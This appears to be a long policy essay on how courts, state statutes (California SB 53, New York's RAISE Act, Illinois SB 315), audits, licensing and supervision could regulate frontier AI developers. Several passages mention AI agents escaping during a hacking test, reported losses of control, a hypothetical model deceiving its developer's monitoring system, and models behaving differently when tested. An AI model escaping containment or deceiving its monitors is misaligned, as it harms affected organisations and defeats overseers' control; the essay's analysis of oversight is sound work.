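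The second order requires an outside party to approve each new model. It has to specify which versions count as new models, because Alder may save a copy of its model every day during a 120-day training run and then adjust the finished version every week. It also has to specify whether Alder needs approval before training, testing or release. If the order settles both points, a breach seems easy to prove, because the court can check whether there is a signed approval from before the relevant date.

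The judge also has to choose an approver and say what it should assess. If the order requires only that the approver be independent, Alder will look for a lenient one. If it requires the approver to find the model "safe", the court leaves the hardest question to a private expert without giving a standard for answering it. Alder would be entitled to ask the judge to review a refusal, and the judge would then face the technical dispute that the order was meant to avoid. Florida's request for "independent third-party guardrails and approval" raises all these problems.

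The third order forbids Alder to build anything more capable than today's best model. To apply it, the judge must first decide how to rank models that are good at different things. Imagine that the court uses two tests, each marked out of 100:

| Model | Computer security | Biology | Average, equal weight | Average, security counted four times |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Today's best | 80 | 60 | 70 | 76 |
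| Alder's new model | 78 | 66 | 72 | 75.6 |

On the same evidence, Alder has broken the order if both tests have equal weight, but has complied if security counts four times as much as biology. No legal principle determines which weighting the judge should use. The order could forbid a higher score on either test, but then it would prohibit a model that was slightly better at biology and much worse at everything else.

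Alder also can't be sure of the model's scores until it has trained the model, and by then it may already have broken the order. It might then avoid running the tests, or improve the model afterwards by giving it better tools. Today's best model may belong to a competitor that has not released it, so neither Alder nor the judge would know where the limit was.

A judge could replace the capability limit with a limit on compute, which Alder can calculate in advance. That would be much easier to enforce, but it would have the weaknesses of any compute threshold, and the judge would have to choose the number. The plaintiff's expert might propose 10^25 operations and Alder's expert 10^27, a hundred times as many. Courts often choose between competing experts, but this choice would decide for years which research a company could do.

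Of the three orders, the ban on false claims is the best suited to a court. An approval order could also work if the judge limited it to a defined event, such as starting another test of autonomous hacking, and gave the approver a list of safeguards to check. That order would be more modest than a halt to all new models, and it would address the conduct that California has the best evidence about.

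### Orders that cross state lines

Florida's request also raises the question of whether a judge in Highlands County can control research in California. As Tom's Hardware points out, the provision Florida relies on makes an injunction "effective throughout the state", which suggests it has no force elsewhere. But the phrase may serve only to extend a local judge's order to every Florida county.

A court with power over a company can generally order it to do things in other places. But the order must remedy a breach of Florida law, and training a model in another state does not obviously breach Florida's consumer protection statute. The requested limits on offering ChatGPT to children apply only to children in Florida, but the requested ban on development, as reported, has no geographic limit.

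Florida's judge could grant a narrower order, forbidding OpenAI to offer a new model in Florida until an outside party has approved it. OpenAI could then release the model elsewhere and leave Floridians with the old one. This would protect consumers in Florida from a defective chatbot, but it would not protect a Florida hospital from AI agents that escaped during a test in California. California is in a better position to deal with testing, because OpenAI is based there and the state can regulate what the company does within its borders.

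Several courts may also give OpenAI different instructions. Often it could satisfy all of them by following the strictest, such as the highest age limit for users. But one judge might require OpenAI to keep every conversation so that a monitor can look for dangerous behaviour, while another orders it to delete children's data. OpenAI could not obey both, so it would have to ask one of the judges to change their order, and neither judge would have to defer to the other.

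Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump called for one light national standard, "not 50 discordant state ones". An executive order cannot by itself repeal a state's consumer protection or nuisance law, but Congress could override many claims under such laws by passing a national standard. Until it does, a nationwide developer may find it simplest to apply the strictest state's order everywhere, which would give one state judge considerable influence over people in the other 49 states.

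## Frontier AI statutes enforced in ordinary courts

When a state sues an AI developer for public nuisance, the judge has to decide what a careful developer would have done. Legislators can answer part of that question in advance by writing specific duties for frontier AI developers and letting the state's attorney general sue over breaches in an ordinary court. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws.

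### Three similar laws

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and a replacement text in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026 with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which passed the state senate by 52 votes to 5 and the house by 110 to 0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The Illinois act is the first state law to require frontier AI developers to undergo independent audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

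All three laws cover companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and they place the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The count includes any later fine-tuning, so a company can't avoid the threshold by training its model in stages.

A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of models it uses only internally. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments. It must also send officials a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is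 following its framework.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's control.

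| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline for an incident report | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that an incident occurred |
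| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Who can seek the main penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Private right of action | Only for employees, over retaliation | None | None under the Act |

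New York and Illinois also require large developers to file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. The filing resembles a licence in that a developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without a current statement, but neither law lets officials reject a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous. The statement covers only matters such as the company's owners, addresses and contacts. If a company fails to file, the agency can hold a hearing and fine it $1,000 a day without going to court.

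Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the main penalties apply only to large developers. If Birch, the invented company with $40 million in revenue, hid an incident, California's attorney general could not make it pay a penalty under SB 53. He could still sue under the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), because breaking SB 53 would be an unlawful business practice.

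A court could also grant an injunction under the UCL, a remedy SB 53 does not provide for breaches of a developer's safety duties. A private plaintiff who had lost money or property might try to sue under the UCL too. Only the attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, but the statute preserves rights and remedies under other laws. A court might still decide that the legislature intended only the attorney general to enforce these duties.

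### What a judge would have to decide

A missing document is the simplest breach to prove. The judge checks what the company's website showed on the relevant date and compares the framework with the statute's ten topics. The parties may dispute whether a vague paragraph covers a topic, and New York makes this more likely by requiring the framework to describe the company's approach "in detail". The company may also have redacted part of the document to protect trade secrets or public safety. The judge may then have to read the original and decide whether the redaction was necessary, as judges regularly do with confidential business records.

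Whether a report is late depends mostly on when the developer discovered the incident and when it reported it. Suppose an engineer at Alder sees signs on 1 March that a model has deceived the company's monitoring system. Alder's safety team concludes on 10 March that this was a critical safety incident, and the company reports it on 20 March. Under California's 15-day limit, the report is on time if Alder discovered the incident on 10 March, but four days late if it discovered it on 1 March. Under New York's 72-hour limit, the report is late either way, because the deadline was 13 March at the latest. A judge can settle the dates from emails and testimony, but if Alder denies that the event was a critical safety incident, the judge has to decide whether it meets the statutory definition, which is a much more technical question.

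In a case about a false statement, the judge compares what the company said with what it knew and did. If Alder reports that outside experts tested its model for biological risks, those experts can testify whether they did. The statement must be materially false or misleading, and a company is not liable for a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. Courts decide similar questions in disputes over company accounts and advertising. A prediction that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe is harder to disprove, but an internal assessment with the opposite conclusion would be strong evidence against the company.

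How easily a court can tell whether a company has followed its safety framework depends on how the company wrote it. A judge can look up the score if Alder promises not to release a model that scores above 50 on a particular hacking test. But if Alder promises extra safeguards for models with "advanced hacking ability and long-range autonomy", the two sides may disagree about what those terms mean and whether a model fits them. Alder therefore has a reason to choose vague wording. It may also weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. No official has to approve the framework or the change.

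A developer that honestly but mistakenly judges a risk acceptable may not have breached these statutes. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The text that replaced it has no such rule, and neither do the California and Illinois laws. All three leave each company to define the level of danger at which it will act.

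The omitted rule would have been hard for a court to apply. Suppose Alder's experts put the chance of its new model causing a catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 per year, while the state's experts put it at 1 in 500. The judge would have to choose between methods that have never been checked against an actual catastrophe. Even if both sides agreed on 1 in 500, the judge would still have to decide whether the model's benefits justified that risk, and the word "unreasonable" provides no method for comparing them.

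California's legislators seem to have recognised the limits of SB 53. They state in its opening findings that they intend to create more transparency, but that collective safety will also depend on developers taking due care. All three laws preserve duties under other law, so a person injured by a model can still sue for negligence and might use a breach of the statute as evidence.

### Employees who report danger

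An attorney general may depend on a company's own staff to learn of a hidden incident, because they are the people most likely to know about it. SB 53 forbids frontier developers to silence or retaliate against covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not to a newspaper. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the person who made the report monthly updates.

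A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This definition may exclude an engineer in another department who sees an alarming test log, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a breach of the law.

An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and SB 53 makes the case easier to win. If Alder dismisses a safety researcher after she contacts the attorney general, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal. Alder must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. A judge can order temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that Alder broke the law, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The judge must also consider whether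 her dismissal would discourage other employees from speaking up.

Ordinary courts are well suited to these cases because the judge decides why a company dismissed someone and does not have to decide whether its model was dangerous. Illinois prohibits retaliation in similar terms. Its AI law creates no private right of action, but it amends the state's general Whistleblower Act, under which employees can bring their own claims. New York's replacement text contains no whistleblower provisions, so employees there must rely on general employment law.

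### How much a breach would cost

One maximum penalty under SB 53 equals 400 maximum penalties under the UCL:

$1,000,000 ÷ $2,500 = 400

When each event counts as a separate violation, a developer faces a much higher maximum penalty under SB 53 than under the UCL. If each of the 80 losses of control that OpenAI reported had been a separate breach of SB 53, the maximum penalty would have been $80 million, compared with $200,000 for each defendant under the UCL.

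Penalties for a misleading statement that reaches many people can be far higher under the UCL than under SB 53. SB 53 does not define what counts as one violation, but its wording suggests that a false statement is a single violation however many people read it. If a court counted each reader as a separate violation under the UCL, the penalty could pass SB 53's $1 million maximum at the 401st reader.

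A $1 million penalty would also do little to deter a large company. Alder, with annual revenue of $4 billion, takes in that much in a little over two hours. If following its safety framework delayed a release, losing a tenth of one week's revenue would cost Alder nearly $8 million. Alder might still comply to avoid bad publicity or a negligence suit. The earlier version of New York's law allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present limits.

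### Why California sued OpenAI under older laws

The New York and Illinois laws have no enforcement record because they have not yet taken effect. In California, the most prominent test of SB 53 so far has been the break-in at Hugging Face, six months after the law took effect. The title page of the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites only the UCL and the public nuisance statute, and the introduction does not mention SB 53.

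This suggests that the state is not seeking SB 53's own penalties. SB 53 may still play a part in the case, because a lawyer who uses the UCL to enforce another statute may not name that statute until the detailed claims. In the introduction, the state alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and misled the public about its safeguards, which would fit breaches of at least two of SB 53's duties.

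The law's definition of a critical safety incident may explain why the law has little or no role. The theft of a model, or a loss of control over one, counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but nobody has suggested that the July break-in injured more than 50 people or caused over $1 billion in damage. The last category is a model deceiving its developer to defeat the company's controls in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

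OpenAI could therefore argue that SB 53 did not require it to report the break-in. The state could reply that OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking, not deception, but the state would still have to prove both the deception and the increased risk. The state can avoid this dispute by suing under nuisance law or the UCL.

Claims under SB 53's other duties would also face difficulties. A breach of internal policy violates SB 53 only if the policy is part of the published framework, and a misleading statement does so only if it concerns catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework. OpenAI could also rely on the defence for reasonable statements made in good faith. The UCL's rule against deception is not limited to those subjects, and the UCL allows the injunction California wants.

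The state may also lack evidence. It complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If the lawsuit produces fuller records, the state could ask to add a claim under SB 53.

The public will find it hard to judge how well SB 53 is working. Incident reports and employees' reports to the state are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general must publish annual summaries of these reports without identifying the companies. An outsider may therefore learn how many incidents developers reported, but not which company had most of them.

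### Private auditors and their findings in court

From 2028, each large developer covered by the Illinois law must hire an auditor every year to check whether it complies with the law's main safety duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier AI safety. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

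The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted documents, although the developer may require it to read them on site and forbid copying. The auditor's report must describe any material departure from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general also gets only a redacted copy, and so might need a subpoena to read the most important passages.

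A developer that fails to obtain an audit breaks Illinois law, but an unfavourable audit is not itself a violation. If the auditor reports that Alder released a model without a safeguard that its framework required, the attorney general would still have to sue Alder and prove the omission. The auditor's conclusion would not bind the court, but the attorney general would know from the report what to investigate.

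California has made audits voluntary. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, creates a system for designating independent verification organisations, private bodies with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law takes effect in January 2027, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating these organisations and procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, security lapses or misleading audit reports.

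AB 1405, a related bill signed the same month, concerns the registration of AI auditors. The version the state Assembly passed in 2025 would have required auditors to enrol with the agency before carrying out audits required by state law, and would have let people report misconduct by auditors. Drafts of SB 813 would have taken effect only if AB 1405 also became law, but the legislature later removed that condition.

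The most important changes to SB 813 concerned lawsuits. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces successive versions of the bill. In an early version, a developer sued for personal injury or property damage had a complete defence if one of the private bodies had certified its model at the time of the injury. A later one replaced this with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, the fact that an audit was performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case.

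Suppose Alder's certified model escapes from a test and damages a hospital's computers, and the hospital proves that Alder had ignored a known weakness. Under the early draft, Alder would win because of the certificate. Under the later draft, the hospital could use that proof to rebut the presumption. If it could prove only that the model had escaped, it would probably lose, because the presumption would outweigh any inference of carelessness from the escape itself. Under the final law, the jury can weigh the audit along with the other evidence.

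Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, has argued that expert standards would help both developers and courts. It warns that jurors without technical expertise may have to judge precautions taken years earlier, and that the technology may have changed too much since then for developers to learn much from the verdict. Fathom has an interest in the matter, since the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names it as the source of the bill.

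The argument supports letting a jury hear about an audit, but it is a much weaker reason to protect the developer from liability. An auditor might miss a danger, or examine a model months before the developer changes it. If certification guaranteed victory in court, developers would look for the auditor most likely to grant it, and injured people would go uncompensated when the auditor was wrong. The final compromise gives developers less reason to volunteer for an audit, especially as a claimant could use an unfavourable one against them.

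The final wording makes the performance of an audit relevant, but it also leaves judges to decide how to treat the auditor's findings. Ordinary evidence rules would presumably apply, so the auditor might have to testify as an expert and answer questions about its methods. SB 813 also provides that failing to comply with a recognised standard does not by itself make anyone liable.

### Federal bills and the fight over state laws

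Congress has considered its own rules for frontier AI developers but has not enacted them. Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026) described a bipartisan House proposal in July that would require large developers to adopt risk-management plans, report safety incidents and undergo audits, with strict penalties for breaches. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced systems to a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Any bill that the present Congress has not passed when it ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

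A federal law could override, or pre-empt, state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a budget bill of a provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The task force still has to persuade a judge that the Constitution or an existing federal law overrides the state law.

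The three frontier statutes use the same thresholds and almost the same definitions, and a developer can usually satisfy all of them by following the strictest, for example by reporting every incident within 72 hours. The main additional burden is the Illinois audit. Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers should not have to follow different rules in every state. This is a reasonable concern about AI law in general, but it is weaker here because the statutes are so similar. The argument for a national standard would become stronger if many more states added their own requirements.

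The three states have also prepared for a federal standard. California and New York let officials accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of the states' own incident-reporting rules. Illinois lets federal compliance satisfy its whole Act, but only if the federal law also requires independent audits. A developer that chooses this option and then breaks the federal rules also violates the state law, so the state attorney general can still seek a penalty.

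Congress would have to decide how much state law to override. It could override only statutes about frontier AI, which would end SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 but leave negligence, nuisance and the UCL in place. If it overrode every state law that affects AI development, it could also end suits like California's. Careful drafting might not prevent disputes. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a federal car safety standard blocked a suit over a missing airbag, even though the federal statute expressly preserved common-law liability.

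States can help enforce a national standard. State attorneys general can, for example, sue companies that break the federal rules on children's online privacy. Congress could do the same for frontier AI, giving developers one set of duties without relying on a single federal agency to enforce them. If Congress overrode the state laws without giving anyone comparable power to enforce the federal ones, developers would have fewer enforceable duties than they do now.

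## Licences, continuous supervision and private oversight bodies

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois give officials no power to stop a developer from training or releasing a model on the grounds that it is too dangerous. To create that power, a legislature would have to set up a licensing authority, appoint supervisors or authorise private bodies to do similar work. An early proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), called for safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that show regulators what developers are doing, and a way to make developers comply.

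### Decisions that do not suit a court

A court can act only when someone brings a case. Suppose Alder, the invented developer, discovers that its unreleased model can disable hospital networks. A hospital or an attorney general could ask for an injunction before any hospital suffers a loss, but only Alder has the test results. An inspector with a right to see those results can learn of the danger without first suspecting Alder of breaking the law.

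Courts are badly suited to some decisions, even when the judge knows all the facts. Lon Fuller (1978), in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication*, argued that people take part in a court case by presenting evidence and reasoned arguments, and that a task is unsuitable for a court if that participation would become meaningless. He called such tasks "polycentric", or many-centred.

One of Fuller's examples is a will that left a collection of paintings to two museums in equal shares. A museum that gets the Renoir may care less about the Cézanne, so the museums cannot sensibly argue about one painting at a time. It would be much harder for courts to set every wage and price in an economy. A higher price for aluminium changes the demand for many other materials, and a rise of four cents affects different people from a rise of three. Fuller compared this to a spider web, in which a pull on one strand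 changes the tension everywhere.

A decision on when and how Alder may release a powerful hacking model is similar. An immediate release to everyone would help hospitals find weaknesses in their systems, but also help criminals. A release to 50 security companies would give defenders a head start, but hurt those companies' competitors and might lead Cedar to rush out its own model. Each possible delay would affect a different group, and Alder and the state could not speak for all of these groups in court. By contrast, a dispute over whether Alder reported an incident within 15 days mainly concerns Alder and the state.

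Fuller thought almost every lawsuit was polycentric to some degree. He imagined a court holding a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If the other crossings are just as dangerous, the railway may have to build underpasses along the whole line, and accidents during construction could kill more people than the underpasses save. Courts can partly correct such mistakes by adapting precedents as later cases reveal the side effects. Fuller's argument is therefore a good reason not to ask judges to set release dates or annual capability limits, but it does little to justify keeping negligence claims against AI developers out of court.

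He thought highly polycentric tasks could be handled either by someone with managerial authority or by agreement among the people involved. An official would face the same interconnected interests as a judge, but would have the advantages in research and consultation that the Supreme Court described in *American Electric Power*, and could change the decision a month later.

### A licence from application to appeal

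*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests that governments begin by requiring developers to report large training runs. They could later require a risk assessment before each run, and eventually government approval, which they already require for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A full licensing regime might take Alder through seven steps.

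1. Application. Alder asks for permission to train, use or release a model, and describes the compute it will use and its plans for testing.

2. Evidence of safety. Alder submits a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is acceptable, with evidence for each claim. Alder has to persuade the regulator, whereas in a lawsuit the claimant usually has to prove that Alder did something wrong.

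3. Evaluation. The regulator or an independent assessor checks the argument and tests the model. If the results are unsatisfactory, Belfield suggests, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

4. Conditions. The regulator might allow Alder to test hacking agents only on computers with no connection to the internet.

5. Monitoring. Alder reports incidents and significant changes to the model, and inspectors check that it is meeting the conditions.

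6. Suspension. If agents escape, the regulator can order Alder to stop at once, without first winning a lawsuit.

7. Appeal. Alder can challenge a refusal or suspension before a tribunal or through judicial review. A court that finds the regulator's reasons inadequate will usually send the decision back rather than issue the licence itself.

Courts would also punish unlicensed training. They would hear claims from injured people too, unless the legislature decided that a licence should protect the developer from such claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal approval of a medical device blocked a patient's claims about its safety. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it held that federal approval of a drug's label did not block a claim that the warning was inadequate. A licence for an AI model could similarly add to negligence law or replace part of it,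 depending on how legislators write the statute.

### Aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft, the manufacturer's production system and each finished plane. Under its guidance for large passenger planes, a catastrophic failure should have a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. Engineers calculate this partly from the failure rates of individual parts. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, so Alder could not produce a comparable figure. Developers also update their models almost weekly, as Dean Ball notes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), while an approved aircraft design may change little for years.

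A company must submit its plans to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it tests a new drug on people, and the agency can stop the trial. A similar rule would suit AI. A licence would have to come before dangerous tests, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing.

But drug companies can rely on established science. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026) points out that they know which risks to look for and how to analyse a clinical trial. Tests of frontier models are largely improvised and change as the models do. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being tested.

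The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses reactors and stations inspectors at the plants. Nuclear engineers have agreed on measures of danger, such as the yearly probability of core damage. A reactor also stays in one place, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights, and revoking the developer's licence would not retrieve them.

The nuclear comparison works better for the chips that developers use to train models. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain for advanced chips involve only one to three companies, whereas each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Governments may therefore find chips easier to track than models.

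Because there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is, a regulator would probably have to base its first licences on whether developers had taken specific precautions, such as isolating their test computers. Evidence of these precautions would be far from enough to show that a model was safe.

### Supervision as Wills describes it

A licensing authority focuses on particular decisions, while supervisors watch a company continuously. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Peter Wills proposes that legislators prohibit certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless the developer submits to supervision. Officials could then read internal documents, interview employees, observe meetings and ask for more information when something worried them.

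Supervisors would also have discretion over how to respond. If Alder's records showed weak containment, a supervisor might first advise the company to fix it, then require changes, delay a release and, in an extreme case, revoke its licence. Wills takes this approach from banking. In 2014, the US Federal Reserve had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest bank holding companies. Such close supervision is practical only if there are few companies to supervise, as there are at the frontier of AI.

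In his longer article, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues that governments should use supervision only if no other form of regulation can achieve their objective, supervision could achieve it, and the objective matters more than the risks of giving officials discretion. He concludes that supervising frontier AI developers meets these conditions.

Whether he is right depends on what legislators want. If they only want to know about serious incidents, a reporting duty with large penalties may be enough. If they want someone to stop a dangerous experiment while it is under way, a report 15 days later comes too late. The test therefore supports supervising experiments and unreleased models more strongly than supervising the advertising of chatbots, which courts already deal with.

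Supervisors may also fail to act on what they know. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Under Wills's proposal, legislators would need to give supervisors deadlines for escalating problems as well as the power to find them.

Courts would have a smaller role under supervision than under a conventional licence. A developer can challenge a formal suspension, but it may have nothing to challenge when a supervisor makes a private suggestion. The developer might follow even an unreasonable suggestion because it doesn't want to antagonise someone who will be inspecting it for years.

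### Regulating the company instead of the model

The compute thresholds in existing laws depend on the properties of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that regulation should apply to large AI developers as companies, as it often does in finance and insurance. The law might cover a company if its annual spending on AI research and development exceeded a certain amount.

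Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model that could work through a problem at length before answering. Much of its performance came from additional training on reasoning and from the computation it used when answering questions, which a training threshold does not count. A smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

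A threshold of $1 billion in annual AI research spending could cover Cedar, the invented company that escaped the compute threshold by training more efficiently. It could also cover Birch, which has spent heavily but earns little revenue. But it would miss a company that reproduced a dangerous model for $50 million. Legislators would also have to count the spending of companies under common ownership together, or Alder could divide its research among several subsidiaries to stay below the threshold.

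Regulating the company also lets officials examine more than the finished model. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention the protection of secret training methods and the risk that an employee could sabotage safety systems. They think a major purpose of regulation at this stage is to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. A dangerous property may first appear during training, and officials who examine only finished models would learn of it late.

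Ball and Ramakrishnan do not say how strict the rules should be. A legislature could use their approach to decide which companies must publish a safety framework, and leave enforcement to an attorney general and the ordinary courts. It could just as well use the approach to decide which companies need a licence.

### Limits on compute and on self-improving systems

Enforcing a compute limit requires counting the operations used. The developer knows what it ran. The data centre's owner, often another company, knows how many chips were in use but may not know whether they were training a model or running one for customers.

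Suppose the limit is 10^26 operations, and Alder rents ten thousand chips in each of two data centres for 100 days. Each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. The records at each data centre would show:

10,000 × 10^15 × 8,640,000 seconds = 8.64 × 10^25 operations

Each total is below the limit, but if Alder used both data centres to train the same model, it performed about 1.7 × 10^26 operations. To discover this, someone would need both sets of records and the power to find out what the chips were doing.

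The law also has to define which computation counts towards the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed attempts and the computation used to generate training data. If Alder abandons one attempt after 4 × 10^25 operations and then succeeds with another 8 × 10^25, it has exceeded the limit only if the failed attempt counts.

Belfield proposes regular usage reports from the largest data centres, verified by audits and eventually inspections. Auditors might also send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip did not respond in time, it might be running undeclared training, and the auditor could detect this without seeing the content of the computation. Governments could make access to large numbers of advanced chips conditional on compliance. A court could fine Alder for breaking the limit once inspectors had produced the evidence, but it could not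 collect that evidence continuously itself.

Belfield accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms let developers build more capable models without using more compute.

A ban on self-improving AI is harder to define because no single quantity measures self-improvement. At Alder, AI might write 95% of the code while a researcher chooses every experiment. At Cedar, AI might write only 60% of the code but also start training a successor without human approval. A limit on the share of code written by AI would penalise Alder, although Cedar has given up more control.

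A better rule might forbid a company to train a successor unless a qualified person had reviewed and approved the plan. Inspectors would still need to check that the review was genuine. Someone who approves 200 plans in an eight-hour day spends less than two and a half minutes on each, on average. Inspectors could find the number of approvals in the records, but they would probably have to interview staff to learn whether anyone ever rejected a plan.

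In 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the British Parliament to prohibit superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*, as an AI system capable of causing serious damage to Britain's security. Officials might not know whether a system met that definition until a developer had built it. The more practical part of the bill would let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", but ministers would have to specify which research counted as a precursor. The bill lacked government support, and the Mondaq article described it as unlikely to become law.

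### Private certifiers and regulatory markets

Ball thinks a central government regulator would adapt too slowly to AI. He proposes that government authorise and oversee several private bodies, which developers could choose to join. Each body would certify that its members met a heightened standard of care. In return, members would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models.

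In Fuller's terms, this relies partly on agreement, because the developer accepts oversight in exchange for something it wants. Early drafts of California's SB 813 offered a similar exchange. Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the organisation behind that bill.

Suppose a customer uses Alder's certified model to steal people's pensions. Under Ball's proposal, the victims could sue the thief, who might have no money, but not Alder. This protection would not cover an escape during Alder's own testing, because no customer had misused anything, or claims under consumer protection and civil rights law. It would be worth most to developers whose models were most useful to criminals, so a lax certifier could do a lot of damage. Because membership is voluntary, a reckless developer that did not fear lawsuits could stay outside the system.

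Hadfield would begin with a compulsory national register of frontier models. Developers would tell the government in confidence how much compute and data they had used, what tests they had run and what risks they knew about. They would not have to meet a safety standard to register. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered, much as employers check that a new employee is legally allowed to work. If the government discovered a serious danger, it could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model.

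Hadfield also proposes a public register linking each AI agent to a person or company. If an unidentified agent orders goods and never pays, the seller may not know whom to sue. The register would make ordinary lawsuits easier to bring, whereas Ball's proposal would prevent some of them.

Her most ambitious idea, which she developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is a regulatory market. The government would set the outcomes it wanted and license several private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Every developer covered by the law would have to hire one. For example, the government might require that a model not make it easier for terrorists to develop a biological weapon than other tools already do. Private regulators would design the tests and set requirements for their clients, and a regulator that failed to achieve the outcome could lose its licence.

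The closest existing model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that makes rules for American securities dealers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, must approve those rules. FINRA has no direct competitor, whereas Hadfield wants several regulators to compete because she thinks competition would attract investment in better ways to test and control AI.

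Her proposal depends on the government being able to tell whether a private regulator is succeeding. Officials can do this for self-driving cars by comparing accident rates. It is much harder for biological weapons, because years without an attack might be due to good regulation or to luck. Officials would have to evaluate the regulator's tests instead, which requires much of the expertise the government hoped to get from the regulator.

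Competition may also make private regulators more lenient. Companies pay credit rating agencies to rate their bonds, and a 2011 study by Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that ratings became less reliable as a third large agency gained market share. Hadfield replies that a private AI regulator would lose its whole business if the government withdrew its licence. She accepts that her proposal would work only if the government oversaw these regulators well.

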